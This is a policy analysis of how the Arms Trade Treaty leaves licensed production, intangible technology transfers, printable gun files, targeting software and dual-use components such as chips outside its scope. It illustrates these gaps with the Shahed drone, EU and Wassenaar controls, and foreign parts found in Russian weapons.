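The Shahed-136 is an Iranian one-way attack drone, which flies into its target and explodes. Russia first used imported Shahed-136s against Ukraine in 2022, then set up its own production of the drone, which it calls the Geran-2, mainly at a plant in the Alabuga special economic zone in Tatarstan. The plant started with sets of parts from Iran and gradually made more of the drone itself. Neither country is a party to the Arms Trade Treaty, so the treaty did not require either of them to assess the transfers.

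If Iran had been a party to the Arms Trade Treaty, the treaty would have covered its exports of finished Shahed-136 drones to Russia. The UN Register's missile category includes remotely piloted vehicles that have the characteristics of missiles and a range of at least 25 kilometres, and the Shahed-136 can fly more than 1,000 kilometres. Iran would have had to refuse the export if it knew that Russia would use the drones in attacks on civilians. Otherwise it would have had to assess the risk of such attacks. By the end of 2022 Russia was sending Shaheds against Ukrainian cities and power stations, so an honest assessment of any later shipment could hardly have found the risk to be low.

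Under Article 4, the same duties would have applied to the first sets of parts, but they would have covered less as the Russian plant replaced Iranian parts with its own. Iran could have sent the drawings, the moulds and the instructors at any time without an assessment. Once the plant no longer needed parts from Iran, neither government would have had any duty over drones that went to Russia's own forces. Firing them into Ukraine is not a transfer, because Russia keeps ownership of them.

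The treaty would have applied to the early shipments but not to the decision to hand over the design, which had the longest-lasting effects. Refusing those shipments in 2022 or 2023 would have left Russia with drawings but no kits to practise on, and might have delayed the factory by months or longer.

Iran's arms exports were nearly five times as high in 2021–25 as in the previous five years, according to a fact sheet by George and colleagues. Russia took 73 per cent of them. Iran accounted for only 0.3 per cent of world arms exports, less than Belgium or Brazil before rounding. The fact sheet lists one-way attack drones among Russia's imports from Iran, but it does not separate drones that came from Iran from any that Russia built under licence, so readers cannot tell from it how much of the capability arrived as know-how.

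### Ukraine as seller of designs

Licensed production can continue after the licensor's country bans military exports to the producer's country, as happened with Ukraine and Russia. In 2005 the Ukrainian company Antonov licensed its An-148 transport aircraft to a plant in the Russian city of Voronezh, and in 2013 Russia ordered 15 of them for its forces. Ukraine banned military exports to Russia in June 2014, after Russia had annexed Crimea, but the plant kept building the aircraft and delivered the last of the 15 in 2018. SIPRI's *Monitoring international arms transfers* explains that this is why its data showed Russia as the second-largest recipient of Ukrainian arms in 2016–20, although SIPRI knew of no major arms that had physically left Ukraine for Russia after 2014.

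The An-148 began as a civilian airliner, and it is unclear from public sources whether the ban applied to it or to existing licences. About 30 per cent of each aircraft was supposed to be Ukrainian components, which the plant may have received before the ban or replaced with Russian ones. Although a government can stop a shipment of components at the border, it cannot recover drawings that it sent nine years earlier.

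Since 2025 Ukraine has been licensing its drone designs to European producers. In September 2025 the British government announced that British factories would mass-produce Octopus drones, which are designed in Ukraine to intercept attack drones such as the Shahed, and that the Octopus drones would be sent to Ukraine. In Germany, the drone maker Quantum Systems formed a joint venture with the Ukrainian firm Frontline Robotics, and the venture handed over its first German-built drone in February 2026.

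Ukraine, which is selling the know-how, is not a party to the treaty, and it would have no treaty duty to assess the licences even if it ratified. Britain and Germany, where the factories are, are parties but have no treaty duty over receiving the designs. When their factories send armed drones back to Ukraine, however, those shipments are exports, and Articles 6 and 7 apply if the drones fit one of the eight categories. Octopus may not fit, because the Register's missile category excludes ground-to-air missiles other than shoulder-fired ones, and a drone that takes off from the ground to hit another aircraft does much the same job. British export law controls it either way.

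The concern with any production licence is where the weapons go afterwards. A British or German factory would need an export licence that met the treaty's standards to sell Ukrainian-designed bombers to a third country, but a Russian factory selling Gerans would not, because Russia is not a party. For weapons on the treaty's list, the licensee's membership therefore matters more than the licensor's, at least once the factory is running. Membership does not, however, restrict what the licensee supplies to its own air force.

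### Counting what nobody ships

No public source shows how much of the world's arms trade takes the form of know-how. The SIPRI Arms Transfers Database comes closest because it includes production under licence. In 2025 Australia received two K-9 howitzers that an Australian factory had built under licence from a South Korean company. SIPRI's *Sources and methods* counts them as a transfer from South Korea worth 9 million of its trend-indicator units, which measure military value rather than price. It assigns each howitzer 4.5 million units, with no discount for local manufacture.

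The export shares in SIPRI's fact sheets therefore already include arms that nobody shipped in finished form, but they do not show how many. Studies of individual countries give some idea. *Arms-Production Capabilities in the Indo-Pacific Region* (Béraud-Sudreau, Liang and colleagues, 2022) found that local industry helped produce 69 per cent of Australia's imports of major arms in 2016–20, measured by volume. This broad measure includes both destroyers that Australia built under licence from Spain and American combat aircraft for which Australian firms made some components. The study also found relatively high levels of licensed production in India and Pakistan, while Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand still imported nearly everything.

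SIPRI leaves out rifles, for which licences and copies matter even more. The Small Arms Survey (2007) estimated that factories using other people's technology made 530,000 to 580,000 military rifles and carbines a year, or 60 to 80 per cent of world output. Only 57 per cent of the weapons these producers made were licensed. If the same share applied to rifles, 228,000 to 249,000 a year were unlicensed copies. The estimate is nearly twenty years old, and the proportions may have changed. It does show that little of the world's rifle production depended on the original designer, even before the treaty existed.

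The record is thin for several reasons. SIPRI counts a licence only when the recipient's forces receive the weapons. If a company hands over a complete set of drawings this year and the factory delivers its first howitzer in 2031, the transfer appears in 2031, or not at all if the factory never delivers. SIPRI does not count technology transfers in their own right, and it leaves out copies made without the supplier's consent. Kozyulin lists SIPRI as one of only two major data systems that cover defence technology, but SIPRI covers technology only when it results in delivered weapons. The other system is the information exchange among the Wassenaar states, which outsiders cannot see.

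Kozyulin also points out that states have no agreed definition of what to report, and that know-how is often included in a larger contract as an offset. The treaty's annual reports cover only shipments of the listed arms, so a party that licensed five drone factories abroad but shipped no drones could truthfully report no exports.

### What national law already controls

Many governments require a licence for exports of military know-how regardless of the treaty, and this is the best reason to doubt that the gap is serious. The EU's military list and the Wassenaar Munitions List, on which at least 38 parties rely, both include technology. EU members must apply common criteria, at least as demanding as Articles 6 and 7, to exports of both military technology and equipment. A German firm that wants to license a drone factory abroad must ask its government for permission, and the government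 must consider how the buyer will use the drones.

National laws also control transfers of weapons technology outside the treaty. According to Kozyulin, an American company needs approval for a manufacturing licence agreement, which covers production know-how, or a technical assistance agreement, which covers training and technical discussions. The American definition of technical data ranges from blueprints to repair instructions. Russia lets only state-controlled firms export arms, and its criminal code punishes the illegal transfer of weapons technology with up to three years in prison.

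Suppliers also have a commercial motive to withhold some production technology. If a licensee still needs its supplier's engines, the supplier can stop delivering them, and the shipments may fall under Article 4 of the treaty. This safeguard is strongest for jet fighters, because few countries can make their engines. It is weak for rifles and simple drones, which a licensee can soon make on its own. These are also the weapons that poorly controlled forces most often have.

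National law leaves gaps. Up to 80 parties do not clearly rely on either of the two lists, and some of them want to become producers. Kazakhstan, now a party to the treaty, was working with Israeli firms to develop rocket and artillery systems for export when Kozyulin wrote. The treaty requires it to assess any sale of howitzers, but only Kazakh law determines whether it must assess the sale of a factory that makes them.

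Governments can also change their national controls without breaking the treaty. European governments are integrating their arms industries through programmes such as Readiness 2030 and Security Action for Europe, and Kirkham cites reports that these may reduce or abolish licensing for transfers within Europe, or extend the use of general licences. Articles 6 and 7 set minimum standards that any such reform would have to meet for weapons and covered parts. They do not apply to drawings and training, so a government could exempt both from its controls and no other party could object under the treaty.

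Licensed technology can also spread further than its owner intended. Owners usually forbid the licensee to pass the design on, but a contractual ban has little effect once a second government ignores it. Kozyulin describes an African state factory that advertised its own versions of a Soviet rifle, a Czech pistol and two German guns. By his account, none of the three countries of origin had transferred the technology to the factory. According to the factory's website, the technology had come from another country's machinery. If every government involved had been a party to the treaty, that country would have had to assess a shipment of the rifles, but not the machines and instructions for making them.

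## Transfers of software and information without a shipment

In the fourth of the drone company's five sales, an engineer emails the foreign defence ministry the aircraft's drawings and the programs that fly and aim it. Nothing passes through customs, but many governments require a licence for the email, under rules they developed separately from the Arms Trade Treaty. The treaty does not require a check on the drawings, and the case for applying it to the programs is weak.

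### Data, assistance and software

Technology on the Wassenaar lists includes technical data and technical assistance, and the Arrangement's *Best Practices for Implementing Intangible Transfer of Technology Controls* (2006) count even a person's skills and working knowledge as assistance. The drawings of the drone's wing are technical data, while an engineer who explains over a video call how to harden the wing's resin is providing technical assistance.

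ML21 on the Munitions List covers software designed or modified to develop, produce or maintain listed military equipment, and software that simulates weapons or runs military command systems. The Wassenaar states added ML22, which covers technology, in 2004, as Bromley and Maletta explain in *The Challenge of Software and Technology Transfers to Non-Proliferation Efforts* (2018). ML22 includes the know-how for setting up a complete weapons factory, even if the factory's individual machines need no licence.

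The controls cover only technology that is "required" for a listed item, meaning the part that gives the item its controlled performance or function. A drawing of the drone's bomb release would normally qualify, but a textbook chapter on gluing carbon fibre would not. Licensing officers in different countries could reasonably disagree about many documents that fall between these two examples.

Whether information is on the control list doesn't depend on how it is transferred. In 2001 the Wassenaar states agreed that their laws should allow controls on listed software and technology regardless of the means of transfer. In another, weaker statement, they expect members to control intangible technology only as far as their legislation allows.

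The 2006 guidance, which is not binding, suggests that governments define in law what counts as an intangible export and when it occurs. They should also find the companies, universities and individuals that hold controlled technology and encourage them to appoint export control officers. Licence holders should record what they sent, when and to whom, and officials should inspect those records, train investigators and punish violations. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a separate regime for nuclear exports, endorsed their own guidance on the subject only in July 2025, according to the group's *Good Practices*.

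### Electronic exports in European law

Regulation 2021/821, the European Union's law on dual-use exports, adopts the Wassenaar standards and makes them directly applicable in every member state, as SIPRI (2026) notes. Its definition of an export includes sending listed software or technology out of the EU by email or other electronic means, making them available electronically to someone outside the EU, and describing the technology over the telephone. Emailing listed technology from a company's Munich office to its Singapore office is therefore an export, even though the information never leaves the company. The regulation added a general authorisation that spares corporate groups a separate application for some of these transfers.

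The regulation controls technical assistance less strictly. A person who helps a foreign customer with a listed item needs an authorisation if the authorities have warned that the item may be intended for weapons of mass destruction, or for military use in a country under an arms embargo. This applies even if the help is given inside the EU to a customer visiting from abroad.

Since the drone is a military aircraft, its drawings fall instead under each EU member state's controls on military exports. These controls follow the EU's military list, and Bromley and Maletta describe that list's entries on software and technology as identical to Wassenaar's. A company in an EU state would therefore need a national licence to email the drawings to the ministry.

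### Disclosure to a foreigner at home

American law goes further and controls some disclosures that never cross a border. It treats the release of controlled technology or software inside the United States to a national of another country as an export, called a *deemed export*. A company in Ohio makes one if it shows controlled drawings to an Indian engineer on its staff. Releases to permanent residents do not count. American law also covers *deemed re-exports*, in which a firm abroad releases American technology to a national of a third country, so a Swedish company may have to keep track of its employees' nationalities.

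The rule exists because the engineer may go home with knowledge that border checks cannot detect. Employers must therefore know the nationality of everyone who can open a file, and foreign staff may have to wait for a licence before they can do their jobs.

European states differ in how they control the transfer of knowledge to foreigners within their borders. Bromley and Maletta report that German guidance lists supervising foreign doctoral students as an example of technical assistance, and that Hungary applies its controls to transfers to foreigners on its own territory. Britain instead screens most foreign postgraduates in sensitive subjects before they can start. Dutch courts have held that screening students by nationality is discriminatory unless an international obligation, such as UN sanctions on North Korea, requires it.

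Deemed exports fall outside the Arms Trade Treaty for two reasons. The treaty does not list technology, and it regulates only international trade. A deemed export takes place within one country, for example in a conversation at an office in Ohio.

### Foreign servers and remote use

Companies now keep much of their data on rented servers, which may be in several countries, and the locations may change without the customer noticing. Governments disagree about whether the drone company has exported anything if it stores its drawings on a server in Iceland and only its own staff in its home country can open them.

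In 2018, according to Bromley and Maletta, Germany treated moving controlled data to a server outside the EU as an export. Britain based its rule on the reader's location, so uploading the data needed no licence but letting someone abroad open it did. The IOE&IT's *Export control compliance experts answer your questions on intangible technology transfers*, from a British trade body, describes the British rule in the same way. The Netherlands also went by the reader's location, but only if the server was secure, and it could restrict the server's location for military items. Since 2020, the American arms regulations have taken a similar approach, and do not treat sending or storing unclassified data as an export if it is encrypted from end to end and stays out of Russia and embargoed countries.

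The British and Dutch approach seems better, because encrypted drawings on a server in Iceland are of no use to anyone there. Its weakness is that the licensing office must trust the encryption and the company's control over passwords. Britain told Bromley and Maletta that encryption does not replace compliance with export controls.

Travel raises similar problems. Some governments consider that an employee who opens a controlled attachment in a hotel abroad has exported it, while others see no breach if the employee does not show it to anyone. In 2017 Britain issued an open licence to let people use their employers' systems while temporarily abroad.

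Remote use is harder to classify because the customer may never receive a copy of the software. If a ministry logs in to a company's computer in another country and runs a flight simulator there, the program stays on that computer and only the results cross the border. A rule against sending software would not obviously apply. The European rule on making software available might apply, and German guidance from 2016 treated granting access from outside the EU as a possible export or act of brokering. The results may also be technical data themselves, for example if the simulator calculates the best shape for a bomb-carrying wing. Governments face a related question about foreign customers who rent AI chips by the hour.

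*Additive Manufacturing of Conventional Military Equipment* (Grand-Clément and Reinertsen, 2026), a study for UNIDIR, finds that states still interpret intangible transfers differently and that firms cannot be sure how the rules apply to the cloud.

### Published information and basic research

The Wassenaar controls do not apply to information "in the public domain", which means technology or software available without restrictions on further dissemination. They also exempt basic scientific research, which seeks new knowledge of fundamental principles rather than a practical result, and the minimum information needed for a patent application.

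The first exemption has a practical basis, since requiring a licence to email a drawing achieves nothing if the recipient can download it from a public website. The exemptions also protect free expression and science, which depends on open exchange. In the 1970s and 1980s, American programmers fought export controls on encryption software partly by arguing that the controls violated free speech.

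Publishing research can itself be an export. In 2012 the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier wanted to publish research showing how to adapt a strain of bird flu so that it could spread between mammals. The Dutch licensing authority required an export licence. Fouchier applied for and received one, but he and his university then challenged the requirement, arguing that the work was basic research and that its contents were already public. In 2013 a court upheld the government's position. In 2015 an appeal court held that the university had no standing because it had received its licence. Bromley and Maletta knew of no similar documented case elsewhere in the EU, and some member states preferred to leave such decisions to universities and ethics committees.

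Under the Dutch ruling, an author needs permission to release the information for the first time, but readers are free to pass it on afterwards. This avoids a loophole. If publishing a secret drawing made it exempt, anyone could escape the controls by publishing it instead of sending it to one buyer.

### Who detects an email

For their 2018 study, Bromley and Maletta questioned licensing authorities, companies and research institutes, mainly in the EU, and discussed a draft with them at a workshop. They report that illegal electronic transfers are harder to detect than illegal shipments, and that illegal in-person training is harder still. Inspectors can compare a company's records with its licences, but the company supplies those records, and they may be false. Dutch customs officials doubted that they could check whether a firm kept its cloud data as secure as it said. Cloud providers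 often refuse responsibility for their customers' compliance.

Enforcement therefore depends heavily on companies that want to obey the law. Large defence firms can train staff and use software that flags controlled attachments, but universities and small firms may not know that they are exporters. Interviews cannot show how many unlicensed transfers go unnoticed, so this study cannot determine whether the controls stop most of them or few.

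Later work describes similar problems. In a paper on civilian technology in military equipment, SIPRI (2025) reports that controls on software that can be sent electronically remain hard to enforce, and that companies with little experience of export law are entering the defence market. In a separate paper on AI, SIPRI writes that authorities need specialised audits and digital forensics to detect and prove violations.

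Enforcement sometimes succeeds. In 2023 the American 3D-printer manufacturer 3D Systems reached a $20 million settlement with the US State Department over alleged unauthorised exports. Grand-Clément and Reinertsen cite the case because it involved technical data sent to several countries and individuals. The penalty may make other firms more careful, but it could not retrieve the data.

A business can also move to a country with looser rules. According to reports that Bromley and Maletta cite, Germany required an individual licence for each export of the surveillance software that Gamma International sold to police and intelligence agencies. Gamma's group later moved this work to offices in countries outside the Wassenaar Arrangement. Bromley and Maletta could not establish how much the licensing rules influenced the move.

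### A printable gun

In May 2013, a month after the General Assembly adopted the treaty, the American group Defense Distributed fired the Liberator, a plastic pistol made on a 3D printer, which builds objects layer by layer from a digital design. The group also put the pistol's design files online for anyone to download. In *Click, print, fire*, an article in a student research journal, Catalán Flores concludes that the pistol itself is a small arm under the treaty. It meets the definition in the International Tracing Instrument because a person can carry it and it uses an explosive to fire a bullet, however it was made.

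The file is not a small arm, because it cannot fire anything. Catalán Flores also concludes that it is not a "component" under Article 4. In the ordinary meaning of the words, parts and components are physical objects. The drafting history confirms this reading, since the negotiators removed technology from the list of things to be covered. Grand-Clément and Reinertsen likewise place intangible transfers outside the treaty, and describe printing as a possible way around Article 4.

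If a dealer in a state party ships 500 of these pistols to a militia abroad, the treaty requires the government to assess the export. It requires no assessment if the dealer instead emails the file and the militia prints the pistols itself, because the file is not on the list and the pistols never cross a border.

Guns printed from digital files are generally less durable than factory-made ones, and advanced printing takes skilled staff and careful finishing, but designs have improved. UNIDIR's *Mitigating the proliferation of 3D-printed small arms and light weapons* (2026) counts at least 52 documented cases of extremists' involvement with printed weapons between January 2017 and August 2025, though it still considers such weapons a marginal part of the illicit market.

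Some governments have made the files for printing guns illegal. UNIDIR names Australia, Canada, Jamaica, North Macedonia and Singapore, and reports that in February 2026 the European Commission proposed that every EU member set a maximum sentence of at least two years' imprisonment for illicitly creating, acquiring, possessing or sharing them. Because these are criminal laws rather than export controls, they can apply to someone who shares a file with a neighbour. Several American states are considering software that would stop printers from making guns, but it would need constant updates and users could get round it.

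International work is slower. A UN expert group on new developments in small arms first met in June 2026. According to a United Nations transcript, it will meet again in 2028 to make recommendations, which states should consider by 2030. The group works under the UN's politically binding programme on small arms, so it cannot change the treaty. Grand-Clément and Reinertsen suggest that the treaty's parties discuss printing and intangible transfers in the informal expert group on scope, if they set it up.

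### Targeting software sold on its own

The Arms Trade Treaty covers missiles, so an official assessing a missile's export must already consider what it can do with its installed software. Software supplied on its own is the difficult case, for example an upgrade that lets a buyer's existing drones recognise and follow vehicles.

The program could reasonably be considered a component under Article 4. Engineers speak of software components, and the article does not say that a component must be a solid object. The article's purpose is to prevent evasion. If the ministry has drones that lack only the program they need to aim, sending it completes them, just as sending missing engines would.

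The stronger argument is that Article 4 does not cover targeting software. The article applies to exports in a form that provides the capability to "assemble" a weapon, and people install programs rather than assemble them. States that want to control software usually list it separately, as the Wassenaar states did in ML21, and the treaty's negotiators knew those lists. Catalán Flores's view that components must be physical also supports this reading, although it concerns design files, which are easier to exclude because they never become part of the gun, whereas a targeting program runs inside the weapon. Grand-Clément and Reinertsen exclude intangible transfers in general, which would rule out a program sent by email, but do not discuss targeting software separately.

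Even a generous reading of the Arms Trade Treaty would leave out some targeting software, such as a program that runs on a headquarters computer and recommends targets to officers, because it is not part of a drone or a missile. Such a program may affect civilians more than any single weapon does, since it can influence where all the weapons are aimed.

The result may also depend on how the company delivers the program. If the company loads it onto a flight computer and ships the computer, the shipment contains a physical part, and Article 4 may apply if that part completes the drone. If the company emails the same program to a ministry that already has the computer, the article probably does not apply. The Wassenaar states sought to avoid this difference in their 2001 statement.

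National law is more likely to cover the program. SIPRI explains that AI software can fall under ML21 if the developer specially designed or modified it for a listed military item, and that algorithms, training data and models might count as technology under ML22. A general learning algorithm would usually not be covered, because it has too many other uses. A model that an arms firm trained on its own labelled pictures of military vehicles is easier to classify. Friling Law's *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies* (2026) discusses the similar question of whether algorithms and model weights are "technical data" or "defense services" under US arms export rules, two categories that the treaty does not have.

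The company's government therefore has no treaty duty to assess the fourth sale. The drawings are clearly outside the treaty, and so are the programs, on the better reading. If the government uses the EU or Wassenaar military list, the company will still need a licence for both. Otherwise, the company may be free to send them to an air force even where the treaty would have forbidden it to sell that air force a drone.

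### Control before release

A government that has doubts about a shipment of drones can stop it at the port or, if it changes its mind later, refuse the next batch. These controls don't work once a technical drawing has been sent, because the recipient can make any number of copies and nobody can verify a promise to delete them. Remote use of software is a partial exception because the seller can close the customer's account, but the customer keeps whatever they have already learned or saved.

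Governments have to regulate the people and companies that hold the information, before they release it. They can require a firm to get a licence before sharing a file and to limit who can open it, and they can inspect the firm's records. They can also screen students and visiting engineers. These measures all require governments to identify who holds sensitive information, which is harder than staffing a port, and they burden people who have no intention of arming anyone.

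A leaked file does not always give the recipient a working weapon. Bromley and Maletta recall that Soviet scientists needed four years to test a nuclear bomb after the spy Klaus Fuchs gave them a detailed description of the American one, because they had to work out much of what the Americans had learned through practice. They conclude from this and other cases that data often has a limited effect without people to explain it, as do both without controlled goods. The delay will be shorter for a plastic pistol than for a jet engine. Where the delay is long, a government that has lost control of the drawings can still refuse to let its engineers go abroad to teach the recipient how to use them.

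## Dual-use goods

In the last of the drone company's five sales, the foreign defence ministry orders electric motors and chips of a kind also used in crop-sprayers and camera drones. The treaty does not mention such goods. Brazil opposed including them as early as 2007, and one draft expressly excluded them. Many governments still require a licence for some of them, and need a way to decide which motors and chips officials should examine.

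### What makes an item dual-use

Legal definitions of a dual-use item go a little beyond goods with both civilian and military uses. The EU's rules add items that could contribute to the spread of weapons of mass destruction (European Commission, 2025). China's definition also covers services and anything that could add to military potential, according to Xinhua's *China adds 14 EU entities to export control list* (2026).

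Read literally, both definitions cover nearly everything an army buys, including boots, flour and diesel. A customs officer can't use them to decide which shipments need a licence, so governments add further tests. They may ask what the maker designed the item for, how well it performs, or who will use it and for what. Most export control systems combine all three.

### One chip, three tests

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose circuits the buyer configures after purchase. Phone masts, hospital scanners and cruise missiles all use FPGAs.

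The Munitions List mainly uses the design test, which covers a chip only if the maker designed or modified it for military use. An FPGA from an ordinary catalogue is not controlled under this test, even if a missile cannot fly without it. The test leaves civilian trade almost entirely unrestricted, but it also exempts any commercial product that is good enough for a weapon. It also relies on the maker's own records of what it intended. Under American rules, for example, a part is generally not "specially designed" if the maker developed it knowing that it would go into both military and civilian products.

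The performance test is based on a product's technical specifications, not on anyone's intentions. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025), which set the EU's dual-use list from November 2025 until November 2026, controlled FPGAs with more than 700 digital input and output connections, or with a combined one-way data rate of at least 500 gigabits per second. A separate entry covered programmable chips rated to work above 125°C, below −55°C, or across the whole range from −55°C to 125°C, unless the maker designed them for civilian cars or trains. A chip with 400 connections, a modest data rate and a rating from −40°C to 100°C therefore needed no licence under these entries, but a version of the same circuit rated from −55°C to 125°C did.

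An exporter can apply this test without knowing anything about the customer. Hiding a listed chip inside an unlisted product does not avoid the controls if the chip is the product's main element and the buyer could feasibly remove it. But the test leaves everything below the threshold uncontrolled, and many weapons do not need the best chip. It also applies to a phone company that wants a chip with 800 connections for its masts.

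The third test, a *catch-all control*, requires a licence for an unlisted item because of its expected use or user. The table shows the result of applying each test separately to four sales.

| Sale | Design test | Performance test | Catch-all control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalogue FPGA with 400 connections, to a maker of hospital scanners | No licence | No licence | No licence |
| The same FPGA, to a missile factory in a country under an arms embargo | No licence | No licence | Licence, if someone knows about the factory |
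| FPGA with 800 connections, to a phone company | No licence | Licence | No licence |
| FPGA that its maker modified for a missile, to an ally's air force | Licence | Licence only above a threshold | Usually no licence |

In the second sale, the most dangerous of the four, only the catch-all control can stop the chip.

### What an exporter has to know

The Wassenaar states agreed on a catch-all control in a 2003 statement (reprinted in Wassenaar Arrangement, 2018). It applies to unlisted dual-use items going to a destination under a binding UN arms embargo or a regional embargo that the exporting state observes. The exporter needs a licence if the authorities warn that the items may be intended for a military end-use. An exporter who already knows of such a use must tell the authorities, who then decide whether to require a licence. Each state defines military end-use for itself, but the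 suggested definition is use together with an item on the state's military list.

Flanders and Wallonia place stricter requirements on exporters, who need a licence if they merely have grounds to suspect that an item may be intended for one of the uses that concern the EU, according to the Official Journal of the European Union (2026). Catch-all controls are also spreading beyond the Wassenaar group. Kenya's *The Strategic Goods Control Bill, 2026* (2026) would cover unlisted items because of concerns about weapons of mass destruction, or about military use in a country under a UN embargo.

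The EU has had its own arms embargo on Russia since 2014, so its catch-all control applied to Russia long before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. But a law that refers only to UN embargoes would not restrict military supplies to Russia, because Russia can veto any Security Council embargo against itself.

Exporters can't apply a catch-all control unless they notice that something is wrong. The Wassenaar guidance gives them 35 questions, such as whether the product seems too capable for its stated purpose, whether the stated end user is really a freight forwarder, and whether the customer declines the usual installation or training. A careful buyer can prepare answers to all of these. If a trading company in a third country orders ordinary chips in ordinary quantities, an honest exporter may have no reason to suspect anything.

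Governments can remove some of the guesswork by naming buyers. In October 2026 the EU adopted sanctions listings against almost 1,600 people and entities in Russia's military industry and its supply chains, according to *EU adopts its largest-ever package of sanctions listings* (2026), a statement from the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service. A month later the EU tightened limits on dual-use exports to 15 more Russian entities and removed one entity from the list after receiving credible assurances that it would not trade sensitive goods with Russia, according to The Brussels Times' *Russia’s military suppliers face stricter EU trade restrictions, one entity delisted* (2026). Listing can therefore change a company's behaviour. But a new trading company is easy to register, and exporters will not find its name on any list until an investigator connects it to a listed one.

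### How the Wassenaar list works

The Wassenaar dual-use list relies mainly on performance thresholds. Its nine categories run from special materials through electronics, computers and sensors to aerospace and propulsion. Each category has separate groups for equipment and components, for production and test equipment, for materials, for software and for technology. The EU's list follows the same structure but adds a tenth category for nuclear items and includes the lists of other supplier regimes. In the EU code for the FPGA entry, 3A001, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment and components.

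The members most closely watch the items on two shorter lists, the Sensitive List and the Very Sensitive List. When they choose what to control, they consider how much an item matters to military capability, whether buyers can get it from other countries, and whether the group can describe it clearly and control it effectively. Many useful chips are therefore not controlled, because requiring a licence for a part that dozens of shops sell would burden exporters without stopping many armies from getting it.

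The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015) state that the arrangement will not impede genuine civilian trade. Each member decides on its own licences, so one may approve a sale that another has refused. If the item is on one of the two shorter lists and another member refused an essentially identical sale in the previous three years, the approving member must notify the whole group within 60 days. This notification can embarrass a government that undercuts its partners, but it does not stop the sale.

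The members review the lists regularly and decide by consensus, so any member, including Russia, which is a founding member, can block a new entry.

### Controls without Russia's consent

According to SIPRI, a Russian veto blocked several additions to the lists, and the EU and a growing number of states responded by adopting the controls on their own. The European Commission wrote that the supplier regimes had agreed on only a limited number of changes in 2024 because of Russia's behaviour after it invaded Ukraine.

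EU law complicated this, because the Commission may update the common list only to match commitments member states have accepted in the international regimes or under treaties. To get round this limit, the member states told the Commission in May 2025 that they had all accepted, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", commitments to control additional items. The Commission then added those items to the list that took effect on 15 November 2025, although the Arrangement had not adopted them. The items have their own 500 series of code numbers, which the law firm Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* discusses as a shift in how the EU makes its controls.

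The Wassenaar Arrangement still functions. Its members met in Vienna on 3 and 4 December 2025, and its *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) records that they updated the control lists that year. The EU's latest list, which the Commission announced in September 2026, combines changes that the regimes agreed in 2025 with further commitments that EU members made outside the consensus, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026).

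That list is Delegated Regulation 2026/2288, which took effect on 20 November 2026, according to *Check your material master* (2026), a guide from AEB, which sells export control software. Many of the additions concern chip-making, including equipment for cleaning single wafers and for inspecting the masks used in extreme ultraviolet lithography. Others cover some advanced computing chips, machines for 3D-printing explosives and propellants, and technology for developing compressors for gas turbine engines. Britain planned a similar update for early December. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Notice to exporters 2026/24* (2026) said the update reflected both the regimes' 2025 reviews and wider commitments on semiconductors, computing and materials.

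Individual EU members can also impose further controls. In July 2026 the Commission published a compilation of their national lists, and Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) explains that one member may require a licence for an item because it is on another member's list. An exporter refused a licence in one EU country may therefore face the same obstacle in another.

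These arrangements have limited the damage from Russia's veto, at least among governments that already agree. They don't bind Wassenaar members that prefer the old list, and they do nothing about suppliers outside the group, the most important of which is China.

### Foreign parts in Russian weapons

*Silicon Lifeline* (2022), by the British defence think tank RUSI, examined 27 Russian weapons and other military systems used in Ukraine, including cruise missiles. It found at least 450 kinds of foreign-made component, most from American companies. About 80 of these kinds had been subject to American export controls since at least 2014. On those figures, more than four-fifths were outside those controls before the invasion, so Russia could buy them openly.

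A larger study by the Kyiv School of Economics, *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement* (2024), covered 2,797 foreign components from Russian weapons. Companies based in countries that had sanctioned Russia accounted for 95 per cent of them, and American companies alone for 72 per cent. In October 2025 President Zelensky said that the 549 drones and missiles Russia had fired in a single night contained 102,785 foreign-made parts, or about 187 each. The total was presumably an estimate based on examples that Ukrainian technicians had taken apart.

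All these counts identify the brand on a chip but not who sold it to Russia or when. An American firm's chip may have been made in Asia, sold through two distributors, and stored in a Russian factory since 2019. Recovered weapons are also not a random sample. The studies do establish that Russian missiles and drones depend heavily on commercial electronics, much of which was never on a control list.

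The EU, the United States, Britain and Japan responded with the Common High Priority List, which covers goods that Russia needs for its weapons. The February 2024 version has 50 entries in four tiers, from integrated circuits in the first to production equipment and computer-controlled machine tools in the fourth. The entries are customs codes rather than technical thresholds, which suits border officials because they see a customs code on every declaration but seldom a data sheet. However, the codes are broad, and a single one can cover the processors used in both missiles and washing machines.

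Such a broad list is workable only because it applies to one country at war. Even so, the Kyiv study found that Russia's imports of these goods in the first ten months of 2023 were only about 10 per cent lower than before the sanctions. Much of the trade had moved to other routes, often through China and Hong Kong.

### Chinese supplies to Russia

China joined the Arms Trade Treaty in 2020. In 2024 the US Secretary of State, Antony Blinken, said that China was providing about 70 per cent of the machine tools and 90 per cent of the microelectronics that Russia imported. Blinken's government was arming Ukraine, and the percentages include goods for civilian factories and Western-brand chips that only passed through China. The figures still suggest that Russia would struggle to replace its Chinese suppliers.

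In July 2025 Reuters, citing European security officials and documents, reported that Chinese engines for Russia's Garpiya attack drone had reached the manufacturer labelled as industrial refrigeration units. Chinese motors, batteries, cameras and flight controllers also go into the small drones that the Russian and Ukrainian armies use in huge numbers.

Beijing says that it has never provided lethal weapons to either side, that it strictly controls exports of dual-use goods, and that nobody should interfere with its normal trade with Russia. China has the legal means to control these exports. Since September 2024 it has banned the export of any civilian drone, listed or not, if the exporter knows or should know that the buyer will use it for military purposes. In July 2026 it also banned dual-use exports to 14 EU entities, including the German arms maker Rheinmetall. Xinhua reports that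 the order also bars people abroad from passing Chinese-origin items to these entities, and that it was a response to EU sanctions on 14 firms from mainland China and Hong Kong. China could impose the same ban on dual-use exports to Russian drone factories.

China's claim about lethal weapons matters most under the treaty, because the treaty's scope is limited to nearly the same goods. The following table applies that limit to the kinds of goods in these reports.

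| Export from China to Russia | Does the treaty require an assessment? |
|---|---|
| Machine tool for an arms factory | No |
| Commercial chip | No |
| Unarmed camera drone | No |
| Engine for an attack drone | Normally no, but perhaps if it completes the buyer's set of parts |
| Full set of parts for an attack drone | Yes, under Article 4 |
| Finished attack drone | Yes, under Article 2 |

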